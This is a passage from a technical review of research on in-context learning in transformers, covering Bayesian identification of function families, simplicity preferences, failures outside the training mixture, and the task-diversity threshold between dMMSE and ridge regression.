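Here R_N is the minimax risk of the true family, the smallest worst-case error that a predictor could guarantee if it knew the family in advance. The terms after it are the added error from having to identify the family, which falls exponentially with N.

The two exponentials cover two kinds of context. Each example lowers a wrong family's log-odds by D on average. In most contexts the log-odds fall at least half that fast, so the prior odds against the true family are multiplied by at most exp(−DN/2). In the remaining contexts, misleading examples slow the decline further. These contexts have a total probability of at most (T − 1)exp(−CN), where C depends on D and on how much this drop varies between examples.

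The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The number of families is finite.
- Every function is bounded, with |f(x)| ≤ B.
- Every new example, whatever came before it, supplies at least D > 0 of evidence on average against each wrong family, and extreme values of this evidence are rare.

The last assumption does most of the work. Once each example supplies a fixed amount of evidence, exponential decline is close to automatic, so the real question for any two families is whether such a D exists and how large it is. Wakayama and Suzuki work it out for linear functions against combinations of higher-order basis functions that are uncorrelated with every linear function. In that case

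D = Δ²/(4(σ² + V))

where Δ² is the average squared value of the true function, none of which the wrong family can express, and V bounds the prior variance of the function values. More label noise makes D smaller and identification slower, but the effect is slight until σ² is comparable to V. Even for these well-separated families, the guarantee holds only after an initial number of examples, whereas the theorem asks for it from the first.

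Theorem 3.3 is about the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it makes no assumption about the transformer. A second result, Theorem 3.2, bounds the Bayes gap and does need a special architecture, called uniform attention. The network encodes each example separately as m features, averages the encodings with equal weights, and decodes the average together with the query. Equal weights lose nothing in principle here, because the order of the examples carries no information. If the Bayes-optimal prediction changes smoothly with the examples, and training on n sequences of N examples finds the lowest possible training loss, the expected gap is of order

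m^(−2/(d+1)) + m/(nN) + 1/n

up to logarithmic factors. More features let the network approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor better, but they also require more training data. Extending the bound to softmax attention is an open problem, because softmax weights depend on the whole context.

### Measured rates of identification

The experiments used a GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and softmax attention. In the first experiment, d = 5 and σ = 0.1, and each sequence came from one of two equally common families, y = w·x or y = w·tanh(x), where tanh maps each input coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. After training on 12.8 million sequences, the model had a Bayes gap below 0.01. Within three or four examples, its error essentially matched that of an oracle, a Bayes-optimal predictor that knows the family.

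That speed is due in large part to the priors. The prior mean of every weight is 3 in the linear family and −3 in the tanh family. By a rough calculation, the two families' central predictions for the first label typically differ by about 11, while labels within a family scatter around the central prediction by only about 2. The model can mostly tell the families apart by the sign of the weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could distinguish a linear function from a tanh one if both had the same prior.

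A harder version adds a third family, in which each coordinate x becomes x|x|, and varies the noise level. The table shows the average posterior probability of the two wrong families, followed by the squared errors after five examples.

| σ | Wrong families, 3 examples | Wrong families, 5 examples | Transformer's error | Bayes-optimal error | Oracle's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0010 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
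| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.0054 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

Noisier labels slow identification, as the formula for D predicts. Between the third and fifth examples, the probability of the wrong families falls by a factor of 67 at the lowest noise level and 17 at the highest. These probabilities come from the exact posterior, not from the transformer. The transformer's error was within 7% of the Bayes-optimal error after one example and within 14% after three. After five examples at σ = 0.1, it was 43% higher than the Bayes-optimal error, though both were small by then.

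The wrong families can add a lot of error even when their probability is low, because the last term of the variance formula multiplies the probabilities by the squared distance between the families' predictions, which can be very large. At σ = 0.1, the wrong families have a probability of only 0.001 after five examples, but the Bayes-optimal error is eight times the oracle's. At σ = 0.5, they are five times as probable, but the Bayes-optimal error is only 1% above the oracle's. The extra error comes from a few contexts that happen to be misleading, so the comparison between rows is probably noisy.

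Theorem 3.3 does not strictly apply to these experiments, because the weights and inputs are Gaussian and the functions are therefore unbounded. The results agree with its qualitative prediction of fast identification, but measurements at two context lengths cannot establish that the decline is exponential.

### When a richer family contains a simpler one

The assumption of steady evidence fails when one family contains another. Suppose the simple family consists of linear functions that use only the first half of the inputs, and the rich family consists of all linear functions. If the true function is simple, the rich family can also represent it perfectly. As the context grows, the rich family's predictions approach those of the simple one, so each new example supplies less evidence than the last, and no fixed D exists. One might expect a model to default to the rich family, since it never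 fits worse.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues study this case in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. The Bayes-optimal predictor still favours the simple family, for the same reason that it favours a low noise level when the labels nearly agree. A rich family spreads its probability over many label vectors that a simple one could not produce, so it assigns less probability to the label vectors that both can produce.

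A small calculation makes this concrete. Let d = 2, with w₂ = 0 in the simple family and all other weights from N(0, 1). The inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the noise level is 0.1, and both labels are 0.5. The two families give the same estimate, with w₁ just under 0.5 and w₂ = 0, so they fit equally well. Their marginal likelihoods are

- for the simple family: 0.99
- for the rich family: 0.07

With equal priors, the odds are about 14 to 1 for the simple family, because the rich family also allowed for labels that differ widely and the observed labels do not. If the labels are 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the best fit has w₂ near 0.2, and the odds become nearly 4 to 1 for the rich family. Moderate evidence can therefore overturn the preference for the simple family.

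When the labels show no effect of the extra weight, as in the first case, the odds for the simple family are √(1 + s/σ²), where s is the sum of squares of the extra input. At a noise level of 0.5 they would be only 3 to 1. Since s grows in proportion to N, the odds grow roughly like √N for each unused weight. If the function does use the extra weight, the odds for the rich family grow exponentially. A predictor can therefore recognise a rich function much faster than it can confirm a simple one, at least when labels are noisy. Deora and colleagues find the same asymmetry for Markov chains, where each extra parameter lowers a chain's log-likelihood by about half the logarithm of the sequence length.

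When the labels are noiseless (σ = 0), the odds in favor of the simple family become infinite once the first d/2 weights fit more than d/2 examples exactly. A w drawn from the rich family has probability zero of producing such labels, so the posterior probability of the simple family jumps to 1 at example d/2 + 1. The paper's derivation gives large but finite odds in this range because it compares a density over d/2 dimensions with one over N dimensions. Its conclusion that the simple family is more probable is still correct.

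### The linear regression test

Deora and colleagues tested this on noiseless regression with d = 10 and d = 20. Half the training sequences used all d weights, and the other half used only the first d/2. The model had 12 layers and received up to 39 examples. They compared its predictions with least squares on the first d/2 inputs and least squares on all d inputs.

Contexts from the simple family with between d/2 and d examples can reveal which family the transformer has inferred. Both versions of least squares fit every label in these contexts perfectly but predict different values for new inputs. With d = 20 and 15 examples, the restricted version recovers the true w, while the full version, which uses the shortest vector that fits, has an expected squared error of 2.5. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the restricted version. On contexts from the rich family,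 they were closest to those of the full version. Beyond d examples, the two versions agree on simple contexts, so longer contexts can't distinguish them.

In a control experiment, a model trained only on the rich family, with d = 10, stayed closest to full least squares even when the context came from a simple function. So in this setting, the transformer favours the simple family only if its training included that family. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a family absent from training has no prior probability.

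Experiments by Panwar and colleagues on functions built from sine and cosine waves support the same conclusion. The model favored low frequencies in context only when they had been more common in training, not when all frequencies had been equally common.

Training also affects how easily a model learns to tell the families apart. In the regression test, Deora and colleagues used a curriculum that began with d/4 active weights and gradually added more. Without it, the model still learned the restricted solution on simple contexts but took much longer. In their Markov-chain experiments, they varied the share of simple sequences in training from 10% to 90%. Models learned the simple rule even when simple sequences were rare. As the share of simple sequences increased, models had more trouble learning the complex rule and tended to apply the simple one instead. Larger batches, which contain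 more complex sequences per step, reduced the problem. That improvement suggests the problem comes more from a difficulty in training than from a rational response to the prior.

Deora and colleagues also tested for the preference in GPT-4, whose training mixture is not publicly known. They showed it strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three chosen bits. On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 mostly followed the copying rule, and it moved towards the majority rule when the examples fitted only that one. The result, from 50 prompts per setting, is consistent with a Bayesian preference for the simpler rule. It is equally consistent with copying being far more common than three-bit majorities in GPT-4's training text. The regression experiments can separate these explanations only because their designers set the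 prior.

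## Functions outside the training mixture

In the task-family experiments so far, every context could have come from one of the training families. When a context could not have come from any of them, weighing those families against each other cannot give the right answer. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested both situations in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. Their transformers chose almost perfectly among the function classes in the training mixture, but often failed on functions between or beyond those classes.

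### Choosing between trained classes

The experiments use four classes of noiseless function, scaled so that labels from each have about the same variance:

- dense linear functions of 20 inputs
- sparse linear functions, usually with 2 nonzero weights out of 20
- two-layer neural networks with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units
- sinusoids β cos(2πωx) of a single input, with random amplitude β and frequency ω

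A training mixture draws each sequence from one of two function classes, the first with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. The main model follows the 9.5-million-parameter design of Garg and colleagues and trains on about a billion sequences.

With mixture weight w = 0.5 and 16 examples, the transformer trained on both dense and sparse functions did about as well on each class as a baseline transformer trained on that class alone. The error curves also nearly matched at other weights that gave both classes a substantial share, and the small gaps closed quickly as the number of examples grew. Mixtures of dense linear functions and neural networks gave similar results.

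Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that selection is nearly optimal, because Garg and colleagues had found that models trained on a single class match least squares on dense functions and Lasso on sparse ones. (Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero.) But Lasso is not optimal on these sparse functions, which depend on only 2 of the 20 inputs. Three noiseless examples are enough to identify the right pair among the 190 possible ones, so an ideal predictor would have zero error from then on, which Lasso does not achieve. As with Panwar and colleagues' mixtures, the comparison mainly shows that adding a class increases the model's error very little.

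An ideal predictor could identify the class from the same three examples, so the mixture weight should hardly matter after that. The trained model, however, does not follow the exact posterior. When Yadlowsky and colleagues gave it 16 examples from functions with 3 to 7 nonzero weights, its predictions fell between those of the sparse-only and dense-only models. No function with two nonzero weights can fit such a context, so the exact posterior would put all its weight on the dense class. The model behaves more like a posterior that allows for a small misfit, as if the labels were slightly noisy.

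### Between two classes

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether these in-between predictions mean that the model can combine classes. They trained a model on an equal mixture of linear functions and sinusoids of one input, then gave it examples from weighted sums of the two. The model fitted a pure line or a pure cosine well and made reasonable predictions when one of them dominated the sum, but its predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially. By comparison, a model trained only on linear functions came close to the best-fitting line.

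The paper shows these failures as plots of individual predictions, without error values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report error values for a similar test in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a baseline model on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x, cos 2x and sin 3x. They trained a comparison model on the same amount of data, but replaced sin 3x with sums of sin x and sin 2x. The table gives squared errors after 31 to 40 examples, on combinations that neither model was trained on.

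| Test functions | Baseline | Trained on one kind of sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| cos x and cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| sin 2x and cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| all four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

On single sinusoids, both models had errors below 0.0001. On the combinations, the baseline's average error was about 0.05, and extra examples reduced it only slightly. Least squares on the four sinusoids would be exact after four examples.

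Training on one kind of sum cut the average error on the other combinations about thirtyfold. The network can therefore represent the solution, and it learns to add functions when training rewards doing so. Products of sinusoids were harder. Including four kinds of product in training reduced the average error from 0.020 to 0.0022, though that average includes the products the model had trained on.

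### At the edge of a class

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested sinusoids with unusual frequencies. In training, they drew the frequency from a gamma distribution with mean 1, and they report that the probability of a value below 0.01 or above 5 is less than 10⁻⁷. The exact figure is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it from values above 5. Predictions were good for moderately rare frequencies but broke down as the frequency became more extreme.

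This fits the idea that the model needs training data near the test function, but rarity may not be the only cause. A fast oscillation is harder to estimate from a few scattered points, and a small error in the estimated frequency causes large prediction errors at inputs far from zero.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, 2025) avoid this problem by using polynomials, because a fixed number of noiseless examples determines them exactly. They trained a 12-layer model with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then tested it on coefficients from wider ranges. The table shows the results for straight lines, with the error of always predicting zero added for comparison.

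| Largest coefficient | Transformer's squared error | Always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 44 |

Least squares remains exact both inside and outside the transformer's training range. Doubling every label doubles the least-squares prediction, but this does not hold for the transformer's prediction outside that range. So the transformer has not learned least squares as a general rule, even though its predictions within the range are nearly perfect.

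The failure is partly architectural, because standard transformers rescale the final hidden state to a bounded size before producing the output, which keeps every prediction within a fixed limit. But Naim and colleagues trained a model without this step, and it did no better, with an error of 36 at the widest range. They also found that attention in the first layer narrowed to about two positions when the query lay far outside the training range, but spreading the attention out did not fix the failure.

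They report that longer training, a wider training range and rescaling the labels in each context changed the size of the errors but not the overall pattern. The rescaling result is puzzling because multiplying the coefficients by ten also multiplies the labels by ten, so dividing the labels in each context by their scale should give the model the same distribution of inputs whatever the range. Its relative error should then be constant, at least for this kind of shift.

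### What the failures rule out

Given data from the sum of a line and a cosine, a statistician could fit both terms at once, or notice that neither function class fits alone and fall back on a generic method, such as averaging the labels of nearby inputs. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model evidently does neither, so it cannot be using a general model-selection procedure that checks whether the selected class fits well.

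It does not rule out every procedure that scores candidates on the context. Bai and colleagues' post-ICL validation compares its candidates only with each other, so it would return the best one even if all of them fit badly. A posterior over the training classes has the same limitation, because its weights always sum to 1 over those classes. With noiseless labels, three examples of a true sum of a line and a cosine are enough to rule out both classes, and the posterior is then undefined because Bayes' rule divides zero by zero.

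If the model allowed some misfit, as it seemed to with sparse functions, both accounts would predict something close to the best-fitting line or cosine. The model's erratic predictions match neither account. A simpler explanation is that these contexts had zero probability in training, so the model's predictions on them never affected its loss. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that learned the posterior from one that is unconstrained where it had no training data. Training with noisy labels would be a better test, because the exact posterior would then be defined for every context and could be compared with the model's predictions on sums.

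In other experiments, models did come close to the best fit within their training class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained GPT-2-style models on linear functions, on weighted sums of squared inputs, or on small neural networks, and tested each model on the other classes. With enough examples, each model's error approached that of a function from its own training class fitted to the context by gradient descent. The model trained on linear functions also had an error peak near N = d, like the one Garg and colleagues found when they added noise. Both results are consistent with that model running something like least squares, with whatever a linear function cannot express acting as noise.

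A model trained on all three classes was tested on four new kinds of function, including the sum of a linear and a quadratic function. On each kind, its error was about the same as that of the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on neural networks. The model therefore showed no sign of adding linear and quadratic functions together, although its training mixture contained both.

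Wang and colleagues prove a related result for the exact posterior when the prior is a mixture of Gaussian clusters of weight vectors. Under mild conditions, the labels shift the odds between any two clusters towards the one whose central function has lower squared error on the context, regardless of which function produced the labels. A posterior should behave this way when every candidate is wrong but the assumed noise allows for some misfit.

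The predictions on sums of lines and cosines may have been erratic because fitting a sinusoid requires a search over frequencies, and a small misfit can change the best frequency a lot. Least squares, by contrast, gives a sensible answer for any labels. The linear-only model's sensible line is consistent with this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

### Results that go beyond the posterior

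Some transformers do better outside the training distribution than any posterior could. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained models on noiseless linear functions with d = 10. The weight vectors had length 1 and came from a cap of the sphere, which contains all directions within an angle φ of a fixed direction. Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only inside or near the cap. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well in every direction, including the opposite side of the sphere.

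A Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap could not do this, because an average of vectors inside the cap never equals a unit vector outside it. For φ = 120° and a test vector at 175°, that predictor's squared error would be at least 0.25, while the trained model's was close to zero. From training on part of the space, the model evidently learned a rule like least squares that works on the whole space. With a noise variance of 0.25, the change came at about 135°. Similar changes occurred for classification and for small neural networks, at angles that depended on how the researchers sampled the functions.

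Goddard and colleagues point out that every function in their test is linear, so the relation between context and label stays the same. That relation changes in Yadlowsky and colleagues' test, where no rule that works for lines alone or cosines alone extends to the sum of a line and a cosine.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) challenge the negative result more directly in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on scaled versions of three cosine functions, with one cosine per sequence, and found negligible error on all weighted averages of the three. A model trained on only one of the cosines failed on the others. They found the same pattern with Hermite polynomials, another standard set of basis functions.

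Their theory covers linear regression with a single layer of linear attention. If the weight vector w comes from one of two r-dimensional subspaces during training, the best such layer takes one gradient step and, in long contexts, projects the result onto the span of the two subspaces. It therefore recovers any w in that span, including combinations of vectors from the two subspaces that never occurred in training. If w always comes from one subspace during training, the error for a test subspace at angle θ to it approaches r sin²θ plus the noise variance.

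This layer generalises because it is too simple to specialise. Its prediction is linear in the labels, so, like GD++, it cannot use them to infer which subspace contains w. A Bayes-optimal predictor would identify the subspace and need fewer examples, but only if w lay in one of the two. The theorem therefore does not explain why a deep softmax model, which could specialise, also succeeds on the cosines.

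It is also unclear why Kwon and colleagues succeeded where Zhang and colleagues failed. Kwon and colleagues' mixtures stay within one class of functions, which is how they distinguish their work from Yadlowsky and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' baseline does too, since its sinusoids are all multiples of fixed basis functions, so this feature can't explain the different results. However, Kwon and colleagues used three basis functions, a 6-layer model and contexts of 150 examples, while Zhang and colleagues used five basis functions and about 40 examples. Longer contexts may make it less useful to identify the exact function class, which would favour a general rule. Varying context length while keeping the functions fixed could test this.

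### Larger models and wider mixtures

Yadlowsky and colleagues compared models with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters, but only on how well they selected between function classes in the training mixture. Larger models were generally better at this. Both smaller models did clearly worse than the largest on sparse functions, while only the smallest did worse on dense functions.

Larger models have still failed on unfamiliar functions in the tests so far. Goddard and colleagues found the same threshold of about 120° with 2, 3 and 10 layers. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model, on absolute-value and quadratic functions. It failed to learn compositions of them from context unless the fine-tuning data included some compositions, so it needed relevant examples despite extensive pretraining on text. None of these studies trained models of very different sizes on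 one mixture and tested them on combinations, so the effect of size alone is still unknown.

Wider mixtures help by bringing more functions inside the training distribution. TabPFN, an extreme case, trains on a very broad range of synthetic datasets. According to *TabPFN* (2025), it tends to predict better than Lasso on sparse linear problems with up to 10 nonzero weights, even though Lasso is designed for sparsity. This may only mean that the synthetic data include many similar problems.

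*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studies models of this kind and splits their error on real data into parts. One part comes from datasets that the training distribution could never produce. Training does not control this part, so it can be large, small or, if the network generalises well, even negative. Another part is the gap between the network and the exact posterior on the training distribution. This gap was small overall, but some of it persisted for rare kinds of dataset even in larger models, much as Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed on rare frequencies.

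Separately trained copies of the same model also made different predictions, and Hülskamp and colleagues expect the differences to grow as datasets move further from the training distribution. If they do, comparing predictions from several models could reveal that a context fits none of the training classes, which a single model's prediction does not show.

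## From stored tasks to ridge regression as training tasks multiply

A new task can lie outside the training distribution even when every function in training and testing is linear. If training uses only a fixed list of weight vectors, a new vector is almost never on the list, and the best predictor for the list predicts poorly on it. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the length of this list in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Transformers trained on a short list predicted as if no other tasks existed. Those trained on a long list predicted almost like ridge regression, even though the best predictor for the list would have had a lower training loss.

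### dMMSE and ridge regression

Before training, the researchers draw M weight vectors from N(0, I) and fix them as the training pool. M is the task diversity. They build each training sequence from a random vector in the pool, new inputs and new label noise, so the same weight vector recurs in different sequences. The main experiments have d = 8, a noise variance of 0.25 and 16 (x, y) pairs per sequence. The base model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 2 attention heads and a hidden size of 128. It trains for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences.

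The tests use two kinds of task: stored tasks, whose vectors come from the pool, and new tasks, whose vectors are fresh draws from N(0, I). Each kind has its own Bayes-optimal predictor. For new tasks it is ridge regression with λ = σ². For stored tasks it is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE, which is a weighted average of the pool:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾,  pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

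The weights pᵢ sum to one, and a stored vector gets a large weight if it fits the labels in the context well. The formula follows from Bayes' rule with a prior that gives each stored vector probability 1/M and every other vector probability zero.

Noise shrinks the ridge estimate towards zero, whereas in dMMSE it evens out the weights on the training tasks and so pulls the estimate towards the average of those tasks.

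A one-dimensional example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −0.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the new task has w = 0.3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every pair in the context be (1, 0.3).

| Examples | Weight on w = 1 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
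| 16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

After one example, the two estimates are about equally good. However, w = 1 fits the labels slightly better than w = −0.5, and each further example multiplies the odds of w = 1 by about 1.35. After 16 examples, dMMSE assigns almost all the probability to w = 1, which is wrong by 0.7. More data therefore makes dMMSE worse on this task, while ridge regression converges to the true w. On a stored task, dMMSE is more accurate. If the true w is 1 and the first pair is (1, 1), dMMSE estimates 0.98 after that pair, and ridge regression estimates 0.80.

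dMMSE improves slowly on new tasks as the pool grows. By a rough calculation for d = 8, a typical new vector lies at a distance of about 1 from the nearest of 2¹⁵ stored vectors. With a long context, dMMSE's estimate approaches roughly that neighbour, so its squared error in w stays near 1, while ridge regression's falls to about 0.3 after 15 examples. Halving the distance to the nearest stored vector would take about 2⁸ = 256 times as many vectors.

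### Where the behaviour changes

With up to about 2⁶ vectors in the pool, the transformer's error closely matched that of dMMSE. The transformer was nearly optimal on stored tasks but poor on new ones. With larger pools, its error moved towards that of ridge regression, and it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks and somewhat worse on stored ones.

Because this crossover is gradual and its location depends on the amount of training, Raventós and colleagues define a threshold by whether extra training moves the model toward dMMSE or toward ridge regression. They trained with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences for the same number of steps, and measured the squared prediction difference between the transformer and ridge regression. In pools of up to 2¹⁴ vectors, more training brought the model closer to dMMSE. From 2¹⁵ upward, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, on stored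 tasks as well as new ones, even though dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss at every pool size. The base model's task-diversity threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵.

Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. Runs with batches of 128, 256 and 512 also reached the same result when the total number of sequences was equal, so the result does not depend on batch size itself. The researchers infer that the crossover would become a sudden jump with unlimited training, but they are extrapolating from runs of a few sizes.

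Garg and colleagues' success with a pool of only 10,000 vectors, fewer than 2¹⁴, is consistent with this threshold, even apart from the differences in dimension and noise. A model can be close to ridge regression when training stops, though further training would move it away.

The threshold also appeared in the same place when the weights came from a Laplace distribution, for which ridge regression is not optimal. In that experiment, the researchers compared the transformer with one trained on a new weight vector in every sequence. Above the threshold, more training again improved predictions on new tasks. So the model seems to approach the best estimator for the distribution from which the training tasks were drawn, which is ridge regression only when that distribution is Gaussian.

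### New tasks between the stored ones

A model could have low average error on new tasks even if it does well only near stored vectors. To check for this, Raventós and colleagues tested weight vectors along paths between pairs of stored ones, rescaling each vector to the average length of its pair. Without the rescaling, the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length would be about 30% shorter than either, and therefore easier to estimate for any method that shrinks its estimates toward zero.

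dMMSE did badly in the middle of the path with 2⁵, 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁵ stored vectors. With 2⁵, the transformer matched dMMSE along the whole path. With 2¹⁰, it beat dMMSE in the middle but fell short of ridge regression. With 2¹⁵, it matched ridge regression along the whole path.

Perhaps the model does store the pool, but imprecisely, so that its memory covers some of the space between stored vectors. To test this, the researchers replaced each stored point in the prior with a small Gaussian cloud of variance ε². The resulting estimator, smoothed dMMSE, is a weighted average of M ridge estimates, each shrunk towards its own stored vector instead of zero. In the two-vector example, clouds with ε² = 0.25 would bring the estimate after 16 examples back from 0.99 to 0.30, a large improvement.

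The transformer had lower error on new tasks than smoothed dMMSE for training pools of 2¹³ or more vectors, even when ε² was chosen to minimize smoothed dMMSE's error on those tasks. Imprecise storage of this kind therefore cannot explain the model's performance near the threshold. It could still describe the model for smaller pools, where the transformer did not outperform smoothed dMMSE.

All these comparisons use point predictions, and two different posteriors over w can have the same mean. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recovered whole posteriors from transformers trained on problems with d = 8. They had a model extend a context with its own generated labels, then fitted least squares to the completed sequence. Each repetition gave one sample of w. As M grew, the samples moved from dMMSE's discrete posterior towards ridge regression's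 Gaussian posterior. The threshold is therefore not just an effect of comparing means.

Aswadi and colleagues found that at M = 8, on contexts from new tasks, the samples matched neither posterior. They do not know whether the model really departs from both or whether the conditions for their sampling method fail in this case.

### Why the training loss stays above its minimum

Above the threshold, a transformer makes worse predictions on its own training tasks than it could. At M = 2¹⁵, identifying one stored vector takes 15 bits. By a rough calculation, the first seven labels supply about that much, so dMMSE has usually identified the right vector after about ten examples and then makes almost no error beyond the label noise. Ridge regression still has a squared error in w of about 0.7 at ten examples and 0.3 at 15. A transformer that matches ridge regression therefore predicts less accurately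 than dMMSE in the second half of every sequence.

"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means that, above the threshold, the predictions match the posterior mean under a Gaussian prior rather than under the pool of tasks that supplied the training data. Experiments that draw a new weight vector for every sequence cannot reveal this difference, because the two priors are then the same.

A lack of capacity could explain the gap if the model has no room to store the pool. Larger models do have higher thresholds, up to a point:

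| Model | d | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, hidden size 64 | 8 | 2¹¹ to 2¹² |
| 8 layers, hidden size 128 | 8 | 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers, hidden size 256 | 8 | about 2¹⁴ |
| 12 layers, hidden size 256 | 16 | about 2¹⁵ |
| 12 layers, hidden size 256 | 32 | about 2¹⁶ |

Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the base model wider had no effect. Parameter counts give similarly mixed evidence that capacity sets the threshold. In the standard GPT-2 layout, the small and base models have about 0.2 and 1.6 million parameters in their layers, or roughly eight at threshold for each of the M × d numbers in the pool. A constant ratio would suggest a storage limit, but the 12-layer model has about 72 parameters per number at its threshold for d = 8 and only 4.5 for d = 32. Capacity probably limits the small model, but it can't set the threshold in the larger models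 at d = 8.

The last three rows also show that the threshold grows only in proportion to d. The researchers doubled the sequence length along with d and raised the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. dMMSE would need a pool that grows exponentially with d to do well on new tasks, because the pool has to cover the whole space. With 2²⁰ stored vectors, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge regression at every dimension, while dMMSE moved further from ridge regression as d increased.

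Weight decay, which pulls the network's parameters towards zero during training, consistently lowered the threshold as its strength rose over three orders of magnitude. This suggests that a preference for small weights discourages memorising the pool. But with more weight decay, models above the threshold ended up further from ridge regression, so a lower threshold does not mean a better estimator.

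### Whether longer training would change the result

To test whether models simply need more time to reach dMMSE on every finite pool, Raventós and colleagues extended the small model's training from 500,000 steps to 2 million, with 512 sequences per step. The threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

They also tracked the model's distance from ridge regression during training. For pools well below the threshold, the distance first fell, then rose as the model turned towards dMMSE. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calls this temporary stage "transient ridge". For pools of up to 2¹⁰ vectors, the step at which the distance was smallest grew as M^0.47, so doubling the pool delayed the turn by about 40%. For larger pools, the distance kept falling until the end of the long training run, well past the point where the power law predicts a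 turn.

These numbers are strong evidence against the simplest form of the undertraining explanation. If the threshold were just the largest pool that a run has time to memorise, a run four times as long should, by the power law, raise it by a factor of 4^(1/0.47), or about 19, but the threshold did not move. Models above the threshold also ended about as close to ridge regression as models given a new vector in every sequence.

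The evidence is not conclusive. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of each run, so late steps changed the model less than early ones, and training for four times as many steps may not have quadrupled the learning. The two markers also disagree slightly, because the distance to ridge regression fell throughout the run at M = 2¹¹, which the batch-size comparison places just below the threshold.

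Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) go further in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* and call one of their results a refutation. They trained models with d = 8 for 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate. With pools of 256 and 512 vectors, the models moved steadily closer to ridge regression but approached dMMSE faster. Measuring only the distance to ridge regression would miss the faster approach to dMMSE.

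To see how both distances can fall, write the transformer's prediction as

ŷ = ŷ_ridge + a(ŷ_dMMSE − ŷ_ridge) + e

where a is the share of the way towards dMMSE and e is leftover error. If e is unrelated to the gap between the two estimators, the average squared distance to ridge regression is a²G² + E², where G² and E² are the average squares of the gap and the leftover error. Early in training E² is large and shrinks quickly, so the distance to ridge regression can fall while a rises. A falling distance is therefore not enough to show that a model will never turn to dMMSE.

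But the result does not disprove that a threshold exists. The two pools are far smaller than any threshold in the table above, so by the original definition these models could be below it and still moving toward dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues classify them as above the threshold because they still did well on new tasks after 100,000 steps. They expect the models for every pool they examined to move toward dMMSE eventually, though possibly only after a very long run. The comparison with models trained on unlimited vectors is harder to dismiss, because a large value of a would have left a visible difference in the distance to ridge regression.

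Studies of other tasks support both answers. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) trains transformers on Markov chains and reports that the threshold can rise with more optimisation. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a mixture of topics. In its theory, the general solution appears first when there are enough topics and lasts longer as their number grows, but it never lasts indefinitely.

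Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs, also in Markov chains, that memorisation may never occur above a certain number of training tasks. The time between the appearance of the general solution and its replacement by memorisation grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of training chains and K₂ is a fitted constant. This time would become infinite at K = K₂, so they hypothesise that a network trained on more than K₂ chains never memorises them. Their evidence is a curve fitted to runs below K₂, because a run above it that ends without memorisation might still have memorised the chains with more training.

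For regression, the threshold appears consistently in runs of up to a few million steps, but whether it would persist with unlimited training is still unknown.

### Two models in the same basin

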